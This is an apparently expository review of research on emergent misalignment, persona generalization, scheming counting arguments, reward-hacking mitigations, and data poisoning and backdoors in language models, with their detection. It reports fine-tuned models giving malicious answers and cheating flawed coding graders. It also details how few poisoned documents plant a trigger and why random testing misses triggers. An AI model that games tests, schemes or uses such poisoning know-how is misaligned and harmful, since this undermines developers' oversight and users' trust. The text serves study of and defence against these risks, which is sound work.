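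*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain how far a learned behaviour spreads between the roles a model plays. A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, can give the model a role. The paper proposes that all such roles share a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when there is no system prompt. Training in a role close to the default changes the shared part, so the behaviour spreads to other roles. If the role is more distant, the behaviour stays mostly in that role.

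To test this, they fine-tuned two models to show each of four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or exploiting flaws in a coding test, under each of 15 system prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default. After training, they measured narrowness, which is how much more often the behaviour appeared under the training prompt than under the others. The correlation between this distance and narrowness was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

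They also changed the distance from the default directly. Under a prompt that made the model a "playful mentor", they first trained it to reproduce its own default replies to ordinary web text. When they later trained it to exploit coding tests, that behaviour spread much further, and narrowness fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. This is good evidence that closeness to the default affects how far a behaviour spreads between system prompts. But the training examples already contained the behaviour that spread, so the experiment does not explain why training on insecure code leads to advice about killing a husband.

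### Prompts that resemble the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data, and that it looks mysterious only because researchers have described it as a change of character. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's activations lay from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had another AI model rate the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100.

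Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the answer was −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07. Zhang and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model, so individual answers are presumably harder to predict. They also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning predict how well aligned the answers will be afterwards.

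The format of the training examples also affects misalignment. Li and colleagues changed the format of several training sets without changing their content. One set consists of statements of unpopular tastes, which can also cause emergent misalignment. In the rewritten version, a sentence expressing fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos became a short program that returns that sentence. Changing the format reduced misalignment in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5 per cent on average.

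Betley and colleagues had found a similar dependence on the format of the test questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on nearly 15,000 number sequences that GPT-4o itself had generated under an instruction to be evil, and they removed that instruction from the training set. The model gave misaligned answers most often when a question had the same format as the training examples. Models fine-tuned on insecure code also gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, even if they had seemed unaffected before.

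Li and colleagues tested the idea of an evil character directly by comparing models fine-tuned on insecure code with original models that they had either told to be evil or shown eight evil answers. The table gives the correlation between a prompt's distance from the insecure-code examples and the harmfulness of the answer.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Told to be evil | Shown evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
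| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

They conclude that fine-tuning does something different from switching the model to an evil persona. The evidence for this is weaker for Olmo, because telling it to be evil produced almost the same correlation as fine-tuning did.

A test question's distance from the training prompts can't be the whole explanation either. The secure-code control used the same 6,000 requests as the main experiment, so every test question was equally far from them in both cases, yet only the insecure answers caused misalignment. Distance helps predict where a learned behaviour will appear, but it doesn't explain why the model learned to be malicious and not just to write bad code. A malicious character learned in training could explain both, if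 prompts that resemble the training data activate it more strongly.

The two accounts conflict over whether all misaligned models share one internal direction. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo on bad medical advice, after which 4.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Removing the direction extracted from that model reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but removing the one extracted from a version fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent. In GPT-4o, by contrast, the same few features controlled misalignment after fine-tuning on many subjects. Whether models share a direction may depend on the model or on how researchers extract the direction.

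The measurements are also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause contested and cites evidence that misalignment rates shift substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) induced the effect but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. It also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

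### A line between domains

Even without an agreed mechanism, it may be possible to predict how much a behaviour will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. If p is the share of answers that show the behaviour, they found that approximately

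Φ⁻¹(p in the other domain) = α + β Φ⁻¹(p in the trained domain)

where α and β depend on the pair of domains. This is the same kind of line, with the same Φ, that links the accuracy of image classifiers on old and new data.

If α = −0.5 and β = 0.63, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50 per cent of the time would give unsafe repair advice about 31 per cent of the time. If the rate of unsafe medical advice were 90 per cent, the predicted rate for repair advice would be 62 per cent.

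For each of the 14 pairs of domains in the main comparison, one line fitted to all five models together had an R² of at least 0.9. Predictions were less accurate for models left out of the fit, with a median R² of 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. The slope from sports advice to medical advice was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and ranged from 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay reduced the spread to unrelated questions mainly by weakening the behaviour in the trained domain too, so each model mostly moved along its line. This suggests that the models share a bias, since chance differences between runs would scatter the points.

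The slope depended on which layers were trained. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Mukherjee and colleagues compared training only the first three with training only the last three. From medicine to repairs, the slope was 0.63 for the first layers and 0.37 for the last. For unsafe answers, the last layers had the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains. If α is −0.5 in both cases, a model that is unsafe 90 per cent of the time in medicine would be unsafe in repairs 62 per cent of the time with the first layers trained and 49 per cent with the last. If it is unsafe 10 per cent of the time in medicine, the rates in repairs would be about 10 per cent with the first layers trained and 16 per cent with the last. Training just the later layers therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

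These models can give unsafe medical advice at the same rate but differ in their rates outside medicine, as expected if the medical examples leave the task underspecified. Models with equal rates may still differ in loss, so a small structural conflict remains possible. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and models were sycophantic about as often in other domains as in the trained one. Nobody knows why the choice of layers affects unsafe advice but hardly affects sycophancy.

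The main limitation for a developer is that each line applies to one pair of domains, and fitting it requires models already tested in both. A developer therefore can't use it to find bad behaviour in a domain that nobody thought to test.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some researchers argue from underspecification that a very capable AI would probably learn a goal its developers did not intend, since many goals fit the same training. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this reasoning to schemers, models that behave well in training only because doing so helps them gain power later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because every such goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over. The strict counting argument is that there are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being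 equal, we should expect training to select one. Carlsmith prefers a hazier version, in which the many ways to become a schemer only mean that we should take the possibility seriously unless we have some reason to think training will avoid it.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that gets those 992 right gets nearly all the others wrong, so a counting argument would wrongly predict that the network fails on new problems.

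Training can also find bad solutions. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data but fail on new examples. These networks scored below 53 per cent on a test where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training, starting among the same possible networks, found one that scored 98.5 per cent. Belrose and Pope argue that it is a mistake to assume every model that fits the data is equally likely. That assumption ignores inductive bias, and the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

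In the discussion that followed, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth defended a corrected version of the argument. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's weights than complicated ones, so one can count weight settings, or weight each goal by its simplicity. Counting then predicts that networks generalize, and the addition example is no longer an objection. A critic replied that the conclusion now depends entirely on the simplicity weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident the true value is near 0.6.

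The critics also cite the CoinRun agents that learned from a few altered levels to go for the coin, although countless stranger rules also fitted those levels. A defender answered that this evidence doesn't apply to a model that can plan to deceive, because behaving well in training would serve such a model whatever its goal. No training example would then distinguish the intended goal from the others. Much of the disagreement is about whether training would produce a model with a long-term goal and the ability to scheme.

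The fine-tuning experiments support Belrose and Pope's main point. If fine-tuning selected a function at random from all those that fit 6,000 coding examples, the model's answers to other questions would almost certainly be gibberish. But models from several developers gave coherent answers that were bad in similar ways, and their behaviour outside the training data was partly predictable. An estimate of what a model will learn should therefore start from its inductive bias rather than the number of functions that fit the data.

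But an inductive bias doesn't have to favour what developers want. Here, it favoured the broad rule, which surprised even the researchers. This result seems to conflict with the view of Belrose and Pope, who also claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalize "the way humans want".

The experiments can't establish how likely scheming is. The fine-tuned models gave malicious answers openly, and Betley and colleagues describe their behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, whereas a scheming model would try to pass the test. The training examples were also deliberately bad, so the experiments show that bad conduct in one area can spread to others, not that good conduct in training can hide a bad goal.

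### Changing what the examples imply

The security-class control suggests a remedy. If developers cannot avoid some bad behaviour in the training data, they can add a statement that the user asked for it, so that the examples no longer imply that the assistant misbehaves of its own accord.

Inoculation prompting turns this into a general method. Developers train the model with a system prompt that tells it to show the unwanted behaviour, then remove the prompt before they use the model. Zhao and colleagues tested this in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a flawed grader, which accepted any program that defined its own test and passed it. They compared it with ordinary training, a standard penalty for drifting from the original model, and their own method, persona-preserving regularization, which penalizes drift only in the replies the model gives without a system prompt.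 The table shows the range of results under four system prompts, one of which forbade cheating.

| Training | Problems solved | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37–43% | 0% |
| Ordinary | 43–45% | 42–55% |
| Inoculation prompt | 38–40% | 23–45% |
| Standard penalty | 39–42% | 0% |
| Persona-preserving penalty | 43–45% | 0–0.2% |

Inoculation reduced cheating only partly, and the results varied widely between runs. The test used one prompt in one setting, and the researchers who ran it were proposing a rival method. It measured whether cheating itself persists, while the security-class control measured whether bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. In reinforcement learning, a model has to discover how to cheat before training can reinforce cheating, and a prompt that asks for cheating may help it do so.

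The persona-preserving penalty supplies a constraint that the task data lack. It also worked when the researchers wanted the model to keep the trained behaviour under one system prompt but not others. Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under a prompt describing it as "a helpful assistant", but it also mentioned them in 39.4 per cent of replies under other system prompts. With the penalty, that rate fell to 4.5 per cent, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56 to 61 per cent.

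Another option is to repair the model afterwards. After fine-tuning on insecure code had misaligned a model, Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment by fine-tuning the model on about 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* also found at first that a few good examples were enough, but this result depended largely on the length of the responses. Once the researchers equalized the lengths, further fine-tuning could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

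A repaired model may also look better than it is if the tests cover too few kinds of prompt. Some models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned gave misaligned answers only when the prompt contained a particular trigger, so testing them on the same questions without the trigger would have missed the problem.

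## Behaviour planted in training data and missed by tests

Betley and colleagues trained some models to misbehave only when a prompt contained a particular trigger. Someone who can add examples to another developer's training data may be able to plant the same kind of behaviour without the developer knowing. Adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns is called data poisoning.

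Some poisoning shifts a model's ordinary answers. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), a language model with 65 million parameters preferred one of two entities 55.3 per cent of the time after normal training, and 73.9 per cent of the time when 0.1 per cent of the training tokens favoured that entity. Anyone who asks about the two entities can notice such a shift. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until its input contains a rare signal, called the trigger, and then gives the response the attacker chose.

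### Room for a second behaviour

In the two-weight model, one additional example was enough to determine both weights. If an attacker supplies that example, with a target of 5 for the input (1, 0), training ends at the weights (5, −4). These still add up to 1, so the model answers every ordinary example correctly and keeps its perfect held-out score.

Large networks have much more room for planted behaviour, since a network that can memorize random labels can also store a few hundred planted examples. The held-out test score hardly changes, because errors after very rare prompts add almost nothing to the average loss. Drawing the held-out examples from the poisoned collection doesn't help much, since the trigger is as rare there as in the training data.

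### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker has to control a certain share of the training data. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, was a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and others. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to plant a harmless behaviour, producing gibberish after the trigger.

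Success was measured by perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The larger models were trained on about twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them.

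The table compares the 250 documents with the number an attacker would need if success required 0.1 per cent of the training tokens, a share used in earlier work. The comparison uses the study's average document length, about 1,700 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
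| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Larger datasets would protect models if attackers had to plant a constant share of the training data. At 0.1 per cent of ten trillion tokens, for example, they would have to plant about six million documents. If they need a constant number of documents, a larger dataset does not protect the model and probably makes their task easier, because it draws on more sources they could tamper with.

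The two-weight model suggests why clean data might not dilute the effect of poisoned examples. Suppose training starts at (0.5, 0.5) with a step size of 0.1, and many ordinary examples come between one poisoned example and the next. Each poisoned example moves the first weight a tenth of the way to 5. The ordinary examples then restore the sum to 1, which undoes half of that movement without changing the difference between the weights. The first weight's distance from 5 therefore shrinks by 5 per cent per poisoned example, whether a hundred or a million ordinary examples come between them. In a real network, ordinary text does affect the planted behaviour somewhat, because both depend on the same weights. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text only, the backdoor slowly weakened.

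The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments, including one in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset. A formula fitted to the results for one chat model implies that when the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned ones. Other formulas would fit these results about as well, so the precise figure is unreliable.

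Nobody has shown that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. The behaviours planted in pretraining were also simple, and Anthropic notes that earlier studies found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing faulty code or getting around safety training. Evidence is mixed on whether planted behaviour survives later safety training.

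### Looking for the trigger at random

Suppose the trigger occurs in a share q of random test inputs. The probability that n tests all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

If each test has a probability q of containing the trigger, a developer needs n = ln 20 / q tests, or about 3/q, for a 95 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. That is three million tests if q is one in a million, and three trillion if q is one in a trillion, which would take 95 years at a thousand tests per second.

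Even a simple trigger can be rare enough for random tests to miss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random string of a hundred tokens contains a given sequence of three tokens with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹³. Real prompts are not random strings, so a common phrase would turn up far more often. If a model passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that failures occur on fewer than about three in 10,000 such inputs. An attacker, however, can include the trigger in every prompt.

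The formula assumes that testers will recognize the planted response, and q has to include every input that sets it off. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful responses in its backdoored models, which makes such backdoors easier to find. By contrast, the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

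### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Some backdoors cannot be found by any practical method, even one better than random testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. The paper calls such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one appreciably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

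Their first theorem applies to classifiers from any training procedure, but only when testers are limited to submitting inputs and seeing the outputs. It assumes, as digital signatures do, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody without the key can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, just as nobody can forge a signature without the key. Seeing some altered applications doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

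The second theorem is stronger because the tester may also read the training data and all the weights, but it covers fewer models. It applies to networks with one random hidden layer, like those D'Amour and colleagues analyzed, but with cosine functions. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Under a different assumption, the paper gets a similar result for the type of hidden layer D'Amour and colleagues used. The attacker controls the random numbers and therefore knows a harmful change in advance, whereas chance determined which small shift harmed the networks D'Amour and colleagues analyzed.

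Neither theorem shows that a backdoor in an ordinary deep network is undetectable to someone who can read its weights. The first covers such networks, but its backdoor is not designed to withstand inspection of the weights. The second requires the hidden layer to stay random. Ordinary training adjusts every layer by gradient descent, and the paper does not establish whether the backdoor would survive that. Both theorems also concern a company that delivers the finished model. Such a company has far more control over the model than a stranger who adds documents to its training data. The cryptographic assumptions are unproven, although most experts believe them.

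Defenders may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an input neutralizes alterations much smaller than the noise. More noise protects against larger alterations but makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for it.

### What poisoning cannot hide

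An attacker who only poisons data may be unable to get cryptographic protection for a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors whose secret enters training only through labels (the responses attached to the poisoned examples). The model must learn from these examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many representative, correctly labelled examples can therefore run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. An attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

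Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was learnable, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and defenders reconstructed the rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. When the rule was related to a hard cryptographic problem, both the models and the defenders scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The backdoored models had still memorized many of their training examples, scoring 82 to 87 per cent on them. Spare capacity therefore lets a model store arbitrary responses to particular inputs, but a trigger that works on new inputs requires a rule the model can learn.

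This result helps only a defender who already has examples of triggered inputs, perhaps from an investigation after an attack. The first examples are hard to find, as the testing arithmetic shows.

### Controlling and filtering the data

According to Anthropic, attackers are limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their documents into a training set, not by the number of documents they need. Developers can make that step harder by controlling their data sources, but pretraining relies on the open web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to affect about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common training dataset. That is about 1,700 times the share that was enough to plant gibberish in the largest model, so controlling only some sources may not be sufficient.

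Some filters compare new examples with a set the developer believes to be clean, so even a small trusted set needs careful checking. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests of five such filters, whose performance collapsed when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned. One did worse than random selection after a single poisoned image entered a trusted set of 100.

Newer filters can be very effective against attacks like those in their tests. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for multimodal data, such as pictures with captions. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it caught an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisoned examples and wrongly removed 5.4 per cent of the clean ones. Three older filters caught between 7 and 47 per cent of the poisoned examples. If TraceGuard's rates held for 100 million documents, including 250 poisoned ones, about four poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than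 the 100 that failed in the pretraining study. The filter would also discard 5.4 million clean documents, which a developer with plenty of text might accept.

A filter may still miss an unfamiliar attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report that none of the data filters they tested reliably removed the effect of one attack. The effect depended on the share of the training data that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples.

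### Searching a finished model

Developers who download a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to look for backdoors in the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced research towards a scanner for models with published weights. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the scanner extracts text the model has memorized, picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them as possible triggers. Users don't need to know the planted behaviour in advance, but the scanner does not work on proprietary models.

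The method depends on the text a model writes without a prompt containing clues about the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked this on a model with a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 such texts was related to the backdoor. A score based on internal activity ranked that text second, but the text would not have set off the backdoor. The experiment tested only the first step of the scanner, on one model. It suggests that a search may find the subject of a trigger more easily than the trigger itself.

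Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *ToxScreen*, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to look for but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to produce the behaviour never recovered the trigger. The prompts they found were ordinary jailbreaks, which produced the behaviour without the trigger.

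Trying about 24,000 tokens one by one identified the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included it among those tokens. The experiment therefore shows that a defender can recognize the trigger among many candidates, but it does not show that they can find it when it could be any phrase. Some poisoned models were also unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could warn a defender who doesn't know the trigger.

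Kaneko had more success with another search method, which found inputs good enough to reconstruct moderately complex triggers. The backdoored models in that experiment always responded with the same sentence, so the search could target that exact sentence. Many prompts can make a model stop refusing, which probably explains why the searches by Hughes and colleagues found jailbreaks.

### Inspecting internal activity

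A defender can also watch a model's activations while it is in use. The defender then doesn't need to find the trigger in advance, because the attacker eventually has to supply it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on a model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but dangerously when it gave 2024. Their probe, a simple formula that computes a score from the activations, detected when the model was about to misbehave, even though they had fitted it without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

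Researchers planted the backdoors in these models themselves, so the results may not hold for an attacker who expects such a probe. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also used a planted backdoor, a harmless switch from English to French or German, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Features found with sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response, so a developer can't always use a good detector to find what to remove. Switching off certain other features in the main stream of activations that runs through the layers suppressed the planted behaviour.
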